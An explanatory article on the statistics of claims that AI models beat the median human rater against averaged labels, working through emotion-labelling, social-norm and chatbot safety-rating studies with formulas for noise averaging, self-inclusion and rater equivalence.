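# Beating the median human against an averaged label: when the result is a statistical artifact

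## What it means to say a model beats the median human

Researchers test AI models on many questions that have no answer key. People disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe, how rude it is to take a phone call in church, or which emotion a sentence expresses. Researchers therefore ask several raters to judge each item and combine their ratings, usually by taking the mean or the majority vote. They score the model against this combined answer, the averaged label. Often they also score each rater against it and make a median-human claim, which is that the model comes closer to the averaged label than the middle-ranked rater does.

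Critics and defenders disagree about the value of such a result. Averaging cancels individual raters' quirks and mistakes, so a model with few quirks can land near the average without judging any item better than the raters did. But an accurate estimate of a group's opinion is useful, and one person's opinion is often a poor substitute for it.

### An emotion classifier and its raters

A classifier from 2020 shows how the comparison works. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents 58,009 Reddit comments that 82 raters labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three raters labeled each comment, and two more did so if no two of the first three had chosen a label in common. Raters were told to pick only the emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. The team then removed every label that only one rater had picked, which amounts to a majority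 vote when there are three raters but not when there are five, since two votes are still enough.

In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski points out the rule's odd result for the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the last approval and desire. Approval was the only label with two votes, so it became the reference answer, though three of the five raters had not chosen it.

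The usual score for labels of this kind is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a rater's labels that match the reference and the share of the reference labels that the rater found. It runs from 0 to 1. On the September comment alone, the two raters who chose approval and one other label would score 0.67, and the other three would score 0. A model that answered only "approval" would score 1, even though none of the five raters gave that answer.

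Demszky and colleagues took BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and trained it further on 80% of the comments that still had a label. It scored an F1 of 0.46 on comments it had not seen. Kucharski used the raw ratings to hold out one rater at a time and score each against the averaged labels, and found that BERT did better than 87% of the raters.

*Emo Pillars* (2025) reports that a later model scored 0.54 on the same test, above the earlier 0.46. The 0.46 also depends on the averaging method. It is the unweighted mean of 28 category scores, which range from 0.86 for gratitude to 0 for grief. Pooling all the label decisions raises the same model's score to 0.51, as reported in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021). The 87% likewise depends on how the raters' scores are averaged, because a rater who labeled only a few hundred comments may not have seen any examples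 of grief.

BERT also had a large advantage. It trained on more than 40,000 comments with their averaged labels, while the raters reported what they thought each writer felt and weren't asked to guess which labels their colleagues would agree on. Kucharski concludes that the model learned, at best, how the researchers combined the ratings, and points out that it did poorly on other emotion datasets until it got extra training on them. Demszky and colleagues describe the same experiments more favorably, reporting that with only 100 or 200 examples from a new dataset, a model first trained on GoEmotions beat one that wasn't. The two accounts are compatible, because training on GoEmotions helped with new datasets but the model still needed some labeled examples from them.

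Results from newer models point the same way. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of human labels on 2,000 of these comments with the spread of answers from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, all used without further training. On a scale where 0 means identical spreads and 1 means no overlap, the four models' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that had trained on the GoEmotions labels, averaged 0.30. It probably came closer because it had learned from these 82 raters, not because it understands feelings better than GPT-5.4-mini does.

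When raters give numbers instead of categories, studies use other measures. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, regardless of their average levels. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between a score and the reference, in points on the rating scale. A rater can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, a rater who marks everything exactly two points too low has a perfect correlation but a mean absolute error of 2.

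### Three claims from one number

The 87% supports only the claim that BERT's labels were closer to the averaged labels than most raters' labels were. People often take a result like this to mean also that the model can replace a rater, or that it judges the matter better than people do, but both of those claims need further evidence.

A well-known claim that a model beats the median human at judging manners is similarly narrow. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.5 came closer to Americans' average ratings of social appropriateness than any of 555 participants. As the statistician Olle Haggstrom (2025) explains in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, good performance on this task means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgment.

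Beating the median human is useful when the average is exactly what somebody wants to know. Kucharski's example is LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging banks' estimates. Traders put a lot of effort into predicting it, and they needed to predict only that average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They argue that if the target is the share of a group that would find a comment toxic, a person and a model are both estimating it. A steady estimator with a modest bias can beat a single member of the group, whose opinion is one draw from a wide spread. They say the model's estimates have low noise, and they don't claim that it has lived experience.

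Being close to the average is not enough for a model to replace a rater on a panel. Averaging tends to cancel raters' individual slips, but it does not remove an error that a model repeats on every call. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 9, where people averaged 7.7, and forty more calls would probably not correct that. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) say that researchers have no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace people, and they propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

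*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) examines whether models can replace human annotators by comparing individual raters, rather than centering on an averaged label. In text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with the paper's three authors as the main human raters, recent models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Models also disagreed on the same texts that people did, so Nakamura, Tan and Yean argue that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a human label. This is decent evidence for replacing human annotators in that kind of task, and it doesn't depend on a claim about the median human.

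To show that a model judges better than people, one needs a standard that doesn't come from those people's own ratings. Kucharski recalls Francis Galton's 1907 report on a livestock competition, where hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. A machine that came closer to 1,197 than most of the farmers did would almost certainly have come closer to the true weight too, because the scales showed that the average was off by only one pound. The September comment has no equivalent of the scales, because the dataset doesn't record which emotion was behind it, though its writer presumably knew.

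When researchers have the person's own answer, people can outscore models. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, uses participants' reports of how their own moods shifted during a conversation. In a pilot, three outside raters tried to predict those reports and had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.19, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.14. The raters covered only 7 conversations and the models all 200, so the comparison is only suggestive. A different standard can also favor the model. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate GPT-4's emotion labels directly, and they rated the labels highly, a more favorable result than earlier work had found using human labels as the only reference.

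Public accounts easily confuse these claims. The University of Turku's *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans* argues that people could trust ChatGPT's ratings of social features in pictures and videos more than an individual participant's because they were more consistent, but a rater can be consistently wrong. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* goes further, suggesting that a language model may in many situations be more sensitive than people to moral warning signs. Strimling and colleagues were more careful with their own result, and distinguish picking up a collective signal from having human-like social understanding.

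### What to check in each study

How large a win averaging alone could produce depends on the study's design. Five questions cover most of the design details that matter.

1. What did the researchers ask the people to do? The GoEmotions raters gave their own readings, and the participants in the social-norms study gave their own ratings. Guessing how a group would rate an item on average is a different task, called perspective-taking. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people did that task for 555 everyday scenarios, and the models still clearly outperformed the average person. The mismatch of tasks can't be the whole explanation there.

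2. What did they ask the model to do? Strimling and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give, with up to two decimals, while the people chose whole numbers. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked GPT-4 to rate the safety of chatbot conversations itself, with mostly the same instructions that the raters had received. Training belongs under this question too, since BERT had practiced on averaged labels.

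3. How many ratings make up the average? GoEmotions has three or five per comment, the social-norms study about 40 per scenario, and the safety study 112 per conversation. An average of three still carries a good deal of its members' noise. An average of 112 carries very little: when Movva and colleagues split their raters into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95. The number of people on the other side of the comparison matters as well. GPT-4 correlated at 0.59 with the average of all 112 raters, against 0.51 for the median rater, but the average of three random raters reached 0.72. So its rater equivalence, the number of raters whose combined judgment scores as well as the model, was below three. Older benchmarks were loose about this. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that "human performance"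 could mean a majority vote of five workers, an average of individual scores, or one worker's answer checked against the others'.

4. Is the rater's own rating in the average? If it is, the rater gets some credit for agreeing with himself or herself. This self-inclusion hardly matters with 112 raters and matters a lot with three or five. Take away either of the two people who chose approval for the September comment, and no label has two votes left. The usual remedy is leave-one-out, which means scoring a rater only against the others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) has a worked case, with at least four raters per post: the model's ratings lay 0.95 points from the mean of all the raters, and an individual's lay 1.07 points from the mean of the rest. Even that comparison leans slightly toward the model, because a mean with one rater fewer is a noisier target. Inoshita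 (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, warns of a related circle. A researcher who uses the same ratings both to estimate the best attainable score and to grade the classifier can end up with an apparently superhuman result, so Inoshita splits the raters of each comment into two groups.

5. Did the researchers average the model's output? Strimling and colleagues queried each model five times per scenario and used the mean, while a participant rated a scenario once. Averaging removes a model's random variation just as it removes a person's. How much this helps depends on how far the answers vary from call to call, and Amin and colleagues saw only modest gains from averaging repeated answers by one model. This is probably the least important of the five, at least for models that give nearly the same answer every time.

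## How averaging ratings changes the comparison

A simple equation helps show how much of a model's win can come from averaging alone. It treats every rating as a sum:

rating = shared value of the item + individual deviation

The shared value is the average rating the whole group would give the item, and the deviation is how far one rater's score is above or below it. If a group would rate the rudeness of a remark 6 out of 10 on average and one rater gives it an 8, the shared value is 6 and the deviation is +2. Psychologists have long split scores this way to study how reliable their tests are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to labeled data, where the true score belongs to the item rather than to a person taking a test, and the raters are the measuring instruments.

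Two variances describe a set of ratings, where a variance is the average squared distance from the mean. T is the variance of the items' shared values, which is large when some items are much ruder than others. E is the variance of the deviations from those values, which is large when people disagree a lot about the same item. This additive model also assumes that deviations average zero across the group, that they are unrelated to the items' shared values, and that one rater's deviations are unrelated to another's.

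Under these assumptions, two raters have only the shared values in common. The covariance of their scores is therefore T, and each rater's scores have a variance of T + E. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so the typical correlation between two raters, or inter-rater correlation, is

ρ = T / (T + E)

When ρ is 0.26, about a quarter of the variance in one person's ratings comes from real differences between the items, and the rest comes from deviation.

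### One rater against a panel

The mean of the whole group has no deviations left in it, so its variance is T. A single rater's scores have variance T + E, and their covariance with the group mean is again T. The correlation between the two is

T / √(T × (T + E)) = √(T / (T + E)) = √ρ

Averaging k raters leaves the shared value alone and averages the deviations. The average of k unrelated deviations has variance E/k, so E/k takes the place of E:

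√(T / (T + E/k))

To write this in terms of ρ, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by T + E, which turns T into ρ and E into 1 − ρ. Then multiply both by k:

√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It also gives the correlation between the averages of two different panels of k raters each.

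| Raters averaged (k) | Correlation with the group mean, for ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.88 |

Every rater in this table is equally good. The panel of ten does better only because averaging their ratings cancels deviations in opposite directions.

Real ratings can follow the formula closely. The value 0.26 is the square of 0.51, the median rater's correlation with the full average in the chatbot safety study by Movva and colleagues. From 0.26 alone, the formula gives 0.72 for the average of three raters and 0.95 for the correlation between two halves of the panel, both of which match the study's measurements. In psychology, *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) likewise reports that a simple equation very accurately predicted how much a composite rating improves as more people contribute.

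To match the typical rater, a model therefore needs a correlation of about √ρ with the group mean. When ρ is 0.26, the required correlation is 0.51. Squaring that gives the share of variance explained, so the model would account for 26% of the variance in the group means. If ρ were 0.8, the required correlation would be 0.89. The required correlation is lowest on questions where people disagree most, and those questions often have no answer key.

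### Squared error and the constant predictor

Many studies measure distance from the average instead of correlation. A rater's expected squared error against the group mean is E, the variance of the deviations. A model's expected squared error is the square of its bias (its average signed error) plus the variance of its errors around that bias. The model therefore beats the typical rater whenever this sum is below E. If the model is unbiased, the sum is just its error variance. Amin and colleagues derive the same condition for one model estimate against one person's rating, and add a term for shared errors when they average several estimates.

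A model can meet this condition despite visible faults. Suppose raters usually miss the group mean by about two points, so that E is 4. A model that marks items 1.5 points too harshly on average, with a variance of 1 around that, has an expected squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, which is lower than the typical rater's.

"Typical" here means average. A few careless raters can push the average squared error well above the median rater's, so a model may beat the average and still lose to the median rater.

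Even a constant predictor, which gives every item the same score without looking at it, can beat the typical rater. The best constant is the overall mean of the shared values. The predictor's error on each item is then the distance between that item's shared value and the overall mean, so its expected squared error is T. It beats the typical rater whenever T is smaller than E, that is, whenever ρ is below 0.5. With T = 1 and E = 2, ρ is one third, and the constant predictor's expected squared error is 1 while the typical rater's is 2. A rough estimate of the overall mean is enough, since being off by half a point adds only 0.25 to the expected squared error.

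If the shared values and the deviations both follow bell curves, the constant predictor also beats the typical rater on mean absolute error, missing by 0.80 points on average compared with the rater's 1.13.

Inter-rater correlations below 0.5 occur in practice, as the safety ratings show. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology study, found an average correlation between raters of 0.37 when people judged how dominant a face looked. Someone who gave every face the average dominance score would have had a smaller squared error against the group mean than the typical participant. For judgments of gender the correlation was 0.79, so someone who gave every face the average score would probably have had a much larger error than the typical participant.

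An inter-rater correlation above 0.5 doesn't rule the problem out, though, because squared error includes each rater's overall harshness or leniency, which correlation ignores. Suppose T is 3 and the deviations have a variance of 2 after subtracting each rater's overall leniency. Two raters will then correlate at 0.6. If leniency adds another 2 to the variance, the typical rater's squared error is 4, which is worse than the constant predictor's 3. The 0.5 threshold applies when the E used to calculate ρ includes differences in leniency.

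The same example with T = 1 and E = 2 shows why correlation doesn't reward caution:

| Scores | Squared error against the group mean | Correlation with the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's ratings | 2.00 | 0.58 |
| Constant predictor | 1.00 | none |
| One rater's ratings, each moved two-thirds of the way to the overall mean | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Average of three raters | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Correlation depends on which items score higher and on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but not on how widely the scores spread. Pulling all of one rater's scores toward the middle leaves the correlation at 0.58. A constant predictor has no spread, so its correlation is undefined.

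The shared values have a variance of 1, but one rater's ratings have a variance of 3, and squared error counts the extra 2 in full. Pulling the ratings toward the middle removes much of that error and adds only a little, because extreme items now get scores that are too moderate. The adjusted ratings have the same squared error as an average of three people, although they contain no new information about the items. They also beat the constant predictor, which shows that the rater's original scores contained useful information.

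A language model that tends to give moderate scores can benefit in the same way, particularly if the researchers ask it to estimate an average but ask people for their own opinions. A study that reports squared or absolute error should therefore include the constant predictor's score. If the constant predictor also beats the median human, the model's win is very weak evidence that it can tell the items apart, and the model's correlation with the averaged label is more useful.

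### When the rater's own score is in the average

Real averaged labels come from a limited number of people, often including the rater under test. The effect is easiest to see with three raters and E = 1. Their deviations on an item are d₁, d₂ and d₃. Subtracting the averaged label from a rating cancels the shared value.

With self-inclusion, the first rater's distance from the average of all three is

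d₁ − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3 = (2/3)d₁ − (1/3)d₂ − (1/3)d₃

When the average includes the person's own rating, squaring the coefficients and adding them gives an expected squared error of 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. With leave-one-out, the distance is d₁ − (d₂ + d₃)/2, and the expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2. Against the mean of the whole group the raters come from, it would be 1. The same person therefore looks more accurate than that when their own rating is included in the average, and less accurate when it is left out.

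We can compare the raters with an independent judge, such as a model, that is exactly as noisy as a rater but has no score in the average. Its expected squared error is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 against the average of all three raters and 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 against the average of two. Since the judge is as accurate as the raters, a fair comparison should end in a tie.

If the researchers score both the person and the judge against the average of all three raters, the person's error is 2/3 and the judge's is 4/3. This favors the person, whose own rating is part of the average. If they leave the person's rating out of the average for the person but still score the judge against all three, the person's error is 3/2 and the judge's is 4/3, which favors the model. The two tie, at 3/2 each, only if the researchers score both against the same two raters.

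Both effects shrink as the panel grows:

| Raters on the panel | Rater, with self-inclusion | Rater, with leave-one-out | Equally noisy judge, full panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 1.500 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.250 | 1.200 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 1.026 | 1.025 |
| 112 | 0.991 | 1.009 | 1.009 |

With n raters, self-inclusion gives people an advantage of 2E/n. The uneven version of leave-one-out gives the model an advantage of E/(n(n − 1)), which is much smaller and shrinks faster as n grows. A model that beats raters despite self-inclusion has therefore done so at a disadvantage. With three raters, its error variance must be below a third of theirs.

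The social-media study mentioned earlier used the uneven version, and its model was about 11% closer to the average than individuals were. Uneven scoring alone would make an equally noisy judge look about 3% closer, assuming bell-shaped errors and four raters, the fewest that any post had, so most of the model's lead would remain in a fairer comparison.

The effect of noise averaging doesn't shrink as researchers add raters. If a model's error variance is 0.4 and each rater's is 1, the model's expected squared error is 0.6 lower when researchers score both against the same other raters, however many there are. Recruiting more raters removes the distortion from self-inclusion and makes the averaged label steadier, but it doesn't make a single person's rating less noisy.

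Correlations show the same distortions, which can be large. For ρ = 0.26 and three raters, a rater correlates at 0.71 with an average that includes the rater's own scores and at 0.33 with the average of the other two. The correlation with the mean of the whole group from which the raters are drawn is 0.51. Even if the raters scored items at random, each would correlate at 0.58 with the average of all three.

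Neuroscientists dealt with both effects years before language models became common. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) compare patterns of brain activity across people to estimate the noise ceiling, the best a perfect model could do given the noise in the data. They calculate two bounds on it. Correlating each person with an average that includes that person gives an upper bound, because the average contains that person's noise. Leaving the person out gives a lower bound, because the average is based on limited data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains the two bounds in much the same way. With 12 people and ρ = 0.26, the bounds under the additive model would be about 0.57 and 0.45, on either side of the correct 0.51.

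Nili and colleagues also warn against formally interpreting performance comparisons between candidates with different amounts of noise, such as a noiseless model and a measured brain pattern. A claim that a model beats the median human usually involves such a comparison.

### Scoring against one rater at a time

Another approach is to drop the averaged label, score the model against each rater separately and average the results. Under the additive model, this changes the size of the correlations but not their order. A judge's errors are unrelated to the deviations of raters on a panel the judge doesn't belong to, so those deviations increase the spread of the reference scores without adding to the covariance. The judge's correlation with the panel's mean therefore equals the correlation with the whole group's mean multiplied by √(kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)), where k is the number of raters on the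 panel. For a single rater, the factor is √ρ.

The factor is the same for a model and for a person. In the safety study it is 0.51, which reduces GPT-4's score from 0.59 to roughly 0.30 against a single rater, and the median rater's from 0.51 to roughly 0.26 against another person. GPT-4 is still ahead by the same proportion, but both scores are much lower.

Using a single rater as the reference also doesn't change the ranking by squared error, because it adds that rater's error variance, E, to every score. The typical rater's error rises from E to 2E and the constant predictor's from T to T + E, so the constant predictor still beats the typical rater whenever T is smaller than E.

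Majority votes on yes-or-no labels behave differently. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, imagine items that 60% of raters would label positive and a classifier that always answers "positive". The classifier agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, with the majority of three raters 65% of the time, and with the majority of five 68% of the time. As the panel grows, agreement approaches 100%, because a larger panel's majority is more likely to match the label most raters favor, which is the one the classifier always gives.

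Comparing that classifier with a person makes the distortion clearer. Two random raters agree on such an item 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the classifier agrees with a random rater 60% of the time, so it beats a person by 8 percentage points when single raters are the reference. Against the majority label of a very large panel, the classifier scores 100% and the person 60%, which widens the lead to 40 points.

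Resnick and colleagues prove that scoring against a majority vote instead of individual raters can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. For example, if 40% of people find each of two comments offensive and everyone finds a third offensive, a classifier that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 60% of the time on average, and one that always answers "fine" agrees 40% of the time. The majority of a large panel would call the first two comments fine, so against the majority label "always fine" would score two out of three and "always offensive" would score one out of three.

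They recommend scoring against individual raters when a question has no objective answer, or when mistakes on clear cases do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. (They also work out the best way to combine a panel's labels when estimating how many raters it takes to match a model.) Scoring against individual raters better measures how often people would agree with a classifier, but a consistent model can still beat a person.

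### Opinions and slips

The additive model's one serious gap is that it treats every difference between a rater and the group as deviation, whether the rater sees the matter differently or clicked the wrong button. Chew and colleagues distinguish the two. In one of their illustrations, two raters have stable views of the remark "You're being ridiculous". One marks it as offensive on two occasions, and the other marks it as not offensive both times. In another illustration, a rater gives the same remark different labels on two occasions because of a passing lapse. If each rater labels a remark only once, a lapse is indistinguishable from a minority opinion.

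Having the same person rate the same items twice can separate stable personal views from slips. Let P be the part of E that comes from stable personal views and S the part that comes from slips, so that E = P + S. The person's first and second ratings share both T and P, so their correlation is (T + P)/(T + E). Subtracting ρ leaves P's share of the total variance. S is the variance that the two ratings don't share.

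The study of face ratings collected two rounds, so one can do the subtraction:

| Judgment | Correlation between raters | Correlation with oneself | Shared value | Personal view | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.62 | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Gender | 0.79 | 0.87 | 79% | 8% | 13% |

For dominance, slips make up about 60% of the deviation. If participants could rate each face many times without remembering their earlier answers, averaging each participant's ratings would remove the slips and leave their views. Their correlation with the group mean would rise from 0.61 to 0.77. Researchers who average several answers from a model but let each person answer only once may therefore be removing the model's slips and keeping the person's.

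Political opinions also contain a lot of instability. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* uses repeated answers about prominent US political issues and attributes about one seventh of the variation to a single left–right style dimension, three sevenths to people's own stable preferences and three sevenths to unstable answers. The ideological part breaks an assumption of the additive model, since people with similar politics tend to deviate from the group in the same direction. Averaging the ratings of like-minded people therefore won't cancel the deviation they share.

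Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, tested how stable the labels used in language research are. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, including sentiment and offensive language, then labeled them again two weeks later. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. The team had deliberately picked hard texts that earlier raters disagreed about. Carelessness may not explain all of the inconsistency, because someone torn between two reasonable readings may choose a different one each time. The team hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would show which texts were ambiguous and which were matters of opinion, but the results didn't support this.

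In another study design, raters check their old labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters judged whether one statement followed from another in 500 pairs, again chosen because earlier raters had disagreed, and explained each label. Two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. They found errors of their own in 37.6% of the pairs. After the team removed the labels that raters had rejected as their own mistakes, the pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average, so a good deal of the disagreement did not come from mistakes the raters recognized as their own.

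In these data, Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for others. Yet the odds that raters later rejected their own labels were about a third lower for these pairs. This pattern fits considered differences of opinion better than carelessness. The evidence is limited because there were only four raters and the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs partly from the labels.

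If E consists mostly of slips, a model that beats the typical rater may be doing what the rater would do with more time or a second look. If E consists mostly of stable views, the rater loses points for holding a minority opinion, and more care wouldn't help. Few studies collect the repeat ratings needed to tell which is the case. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Most of those with a known interval had collected the second ratings in the same session as the first, so raters may have remembered their earlier answers.

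## Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Chatbots produce far more replies than people can check, so developers often have a language model, known as a safety judge, score how safe each reply is. Before relying on a safety judge, researchers compare its scores with people's, and they often make a median-human claim based on the comparison. The study by Movva and colleagues is useful for examining such a claim because 112 people rated every conversation in it. Its models date from 2024 and are long out of date, but researchers still validate safety judges in much the same way.

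### The DICES conversations

The ratings come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). People chatted with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and tried to provoke it into unsafe answers. Aroyo and colleagues picked 350 of these conversations, none longer than five turns, and recruited 123 raters in the United States of various ages, genders and ethnic groups. Each rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation.

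The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rating counted as unsafe, and about a third of all ratings did. The averaged label is the share of raters who found the reply unsafe.

Some raters did careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of them, including people who rushed or gave every conversation the same label. Movva and colleagues removed only 11, all of whom disagreed with the majority on more than 80% of the conversations. A stricter filter would probably have raised the median rater's score a little, making it harder for a model to beat.

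Google's trust and safety experts also labeled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. A model that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore miss many replies that the experts considered unsafe.

### Five models and 112 raters

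Movva and colleagues asked five models to score each final reply from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They prompted the models either for a score alone or for a one-sentence analysis followed by a score. Because the human ratings were yes-or-no, the team also converted the models' scores to "safe" or "unsafe", usually counting 3 and above as unsafe. The table shows how the converted scores correlated with the averaged label, and roughly how many human raters each result was equivalent to.

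| Model | Score only | Worth in raters | Analysis first | Worth in raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.7 |

The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and the middle half of raters fell between 0.44 and 0.58. GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 put it at the 81st percentile. But only three of the ten results in the table beat the median rater, and GPT-4 fell below the median when it gave a score without an analysis. The team developed its prompts on a separate set of conversations, which guards against tuning them to the test, but quoting the best of ten results still favors the models somewhat.

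The worth in raters comes from the additive model. If a judge correlates at r with the group mean, setting r equal to the correlation for a panel of k raters and solving for k gives

k = r²(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − r²))

With ρ = 0.26 and r = 0.59, k is 1.5. GPT-4 therefore did only as well as the average of one and a half raters, even though it beat about four fifths of the raters individually.

The additive model would closely match the study's results for larger panels whether or not the raters' deviations were related, so the match isn't evidence that they were unrelated. If some raters share the view that chatbots should never give medical advice, for example, that raises the average correlation between raters and has a corresponding effect on the averages of randomly drawn panels, so the model still fits. It would fail for a panel made up entirely of people who hold that view.

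Averaging repeated answers from GPT-4 would have helped very little, because nearly all of its error would have repeated too. When Movva and colleagues had each model rate 330 other conversations twice, its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.94 or more. If GPT-4 was that consistent here too, averaging any number of its answers would raise the correlation of its five-point scores from 0.61 to about 0.63 at most, which is still equivalent to averaging fewer than two raters.

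### Where GPT-4 and the raters disagreed

GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that more than half of the raters found unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot, LaMDA, had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. When a user who was cheating on a spouse asked what to do, LaMDA recommended open and honest communication, and 77% of the raters found this reply unsafe. LaMDA also suggested tea for a cough, which 63% found unsafe. GPT-4 gave both replies the safest possible score.

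The reverse happened in 21 conversations. In 15 of those, LaMDA had said something biased that most raters didn't mind, such as a flattering stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark. In one, a user said white people were the best race in every way, and LaMDA replied that this was a bold statement. GPT-4 rated the reply moderately unsafe, but only 35% of the raters considered it unsafe.

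A 77% majority among 112 raters is too large to be an accident of who was on the panel. Movva and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was more permissive than the raters about advice and stricter about stereotypes. They also note that the raters' full guidelines were never published. The guidelines may have warned against sensitive advice, so a more complete prompt might have reduced the disagreement.

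Some of the raters' own deviations were systematic too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) inferred a set of simple rules from each rater's labels for the same 350 conversations and compared each set with rules inferred from the experts' labels. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if the user brings up a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.

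Some raters misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation, marking a safe reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting, or to ask a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think these raters' view was reasonable, because the policy didn't clearly cover them. Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding but not the disagreement about these replies.

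GPT-4 also failed to predict which groups would object to a reply. Movva and colleagues asked it whether white raters or raters from one other group (Black, Asian or Latino) had found a conversation more unsafe. In all three comparisons, its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. Even when the two groups' shares of "unsafe" ratings differed by more than 20 percentage points, its answers were about the same as for conversations with almost no difference. When they asked it to rate a conversation as a particular group would, it usually gave the same rating as it did without that instruction.

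The team could not tell whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. All ten of its correlations with groups defined by race and gender were within the range that random groups of the same size would produce, but those ranges were wide (0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, for example). Later researchers have used DICES to test estimates of group averages more directly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a similar attempt with AI-generated images, in which small open models' simulations of different groups' safety ratings left much room for improvement.

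### A safety judge and 27 clinicians

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited chatbots in mental-health conversations and compared their safety judge with individual clinicians instead of an average. A language model played users with problems such as depression, psychosis or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

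To check the automated judge's scores, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States rated 375 replies, each shown with the user message before it. The judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with an individual doctor's, while the scores of two doctors who rated the same reply correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment.

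Both figures use one clinician as the reference, so the comparison is fairer than one between a judge's score against an average and two people's agreement. The additive model turns it into a number of clinicians:

1. The inter-rater correlation ρ is 0.41, so one clinician would correlate at √0.41 = 0.64 with the mean of all clinicians.
2. Dividing the judge's 0.49 by 0.64 removes the effect of the single clinician's noise and gives a correlation of 0.77 with that same mean.
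3. The average of two clinicians would correlate at 0.76, so the judge is worth about two clinicians.

This estimate is very rough. Only 104 replies had ratings from at least two clinicians, so a 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. The judge would be equivalent to 0.6 of a clinician if the true value were 0.56, and would match the mean of all clinicians perfectly if it were 0.24. The data don't even show that the judge agrees with clinicians more than clinicians agree with one another, since the gap of 0.08 is smaller than its standard error.

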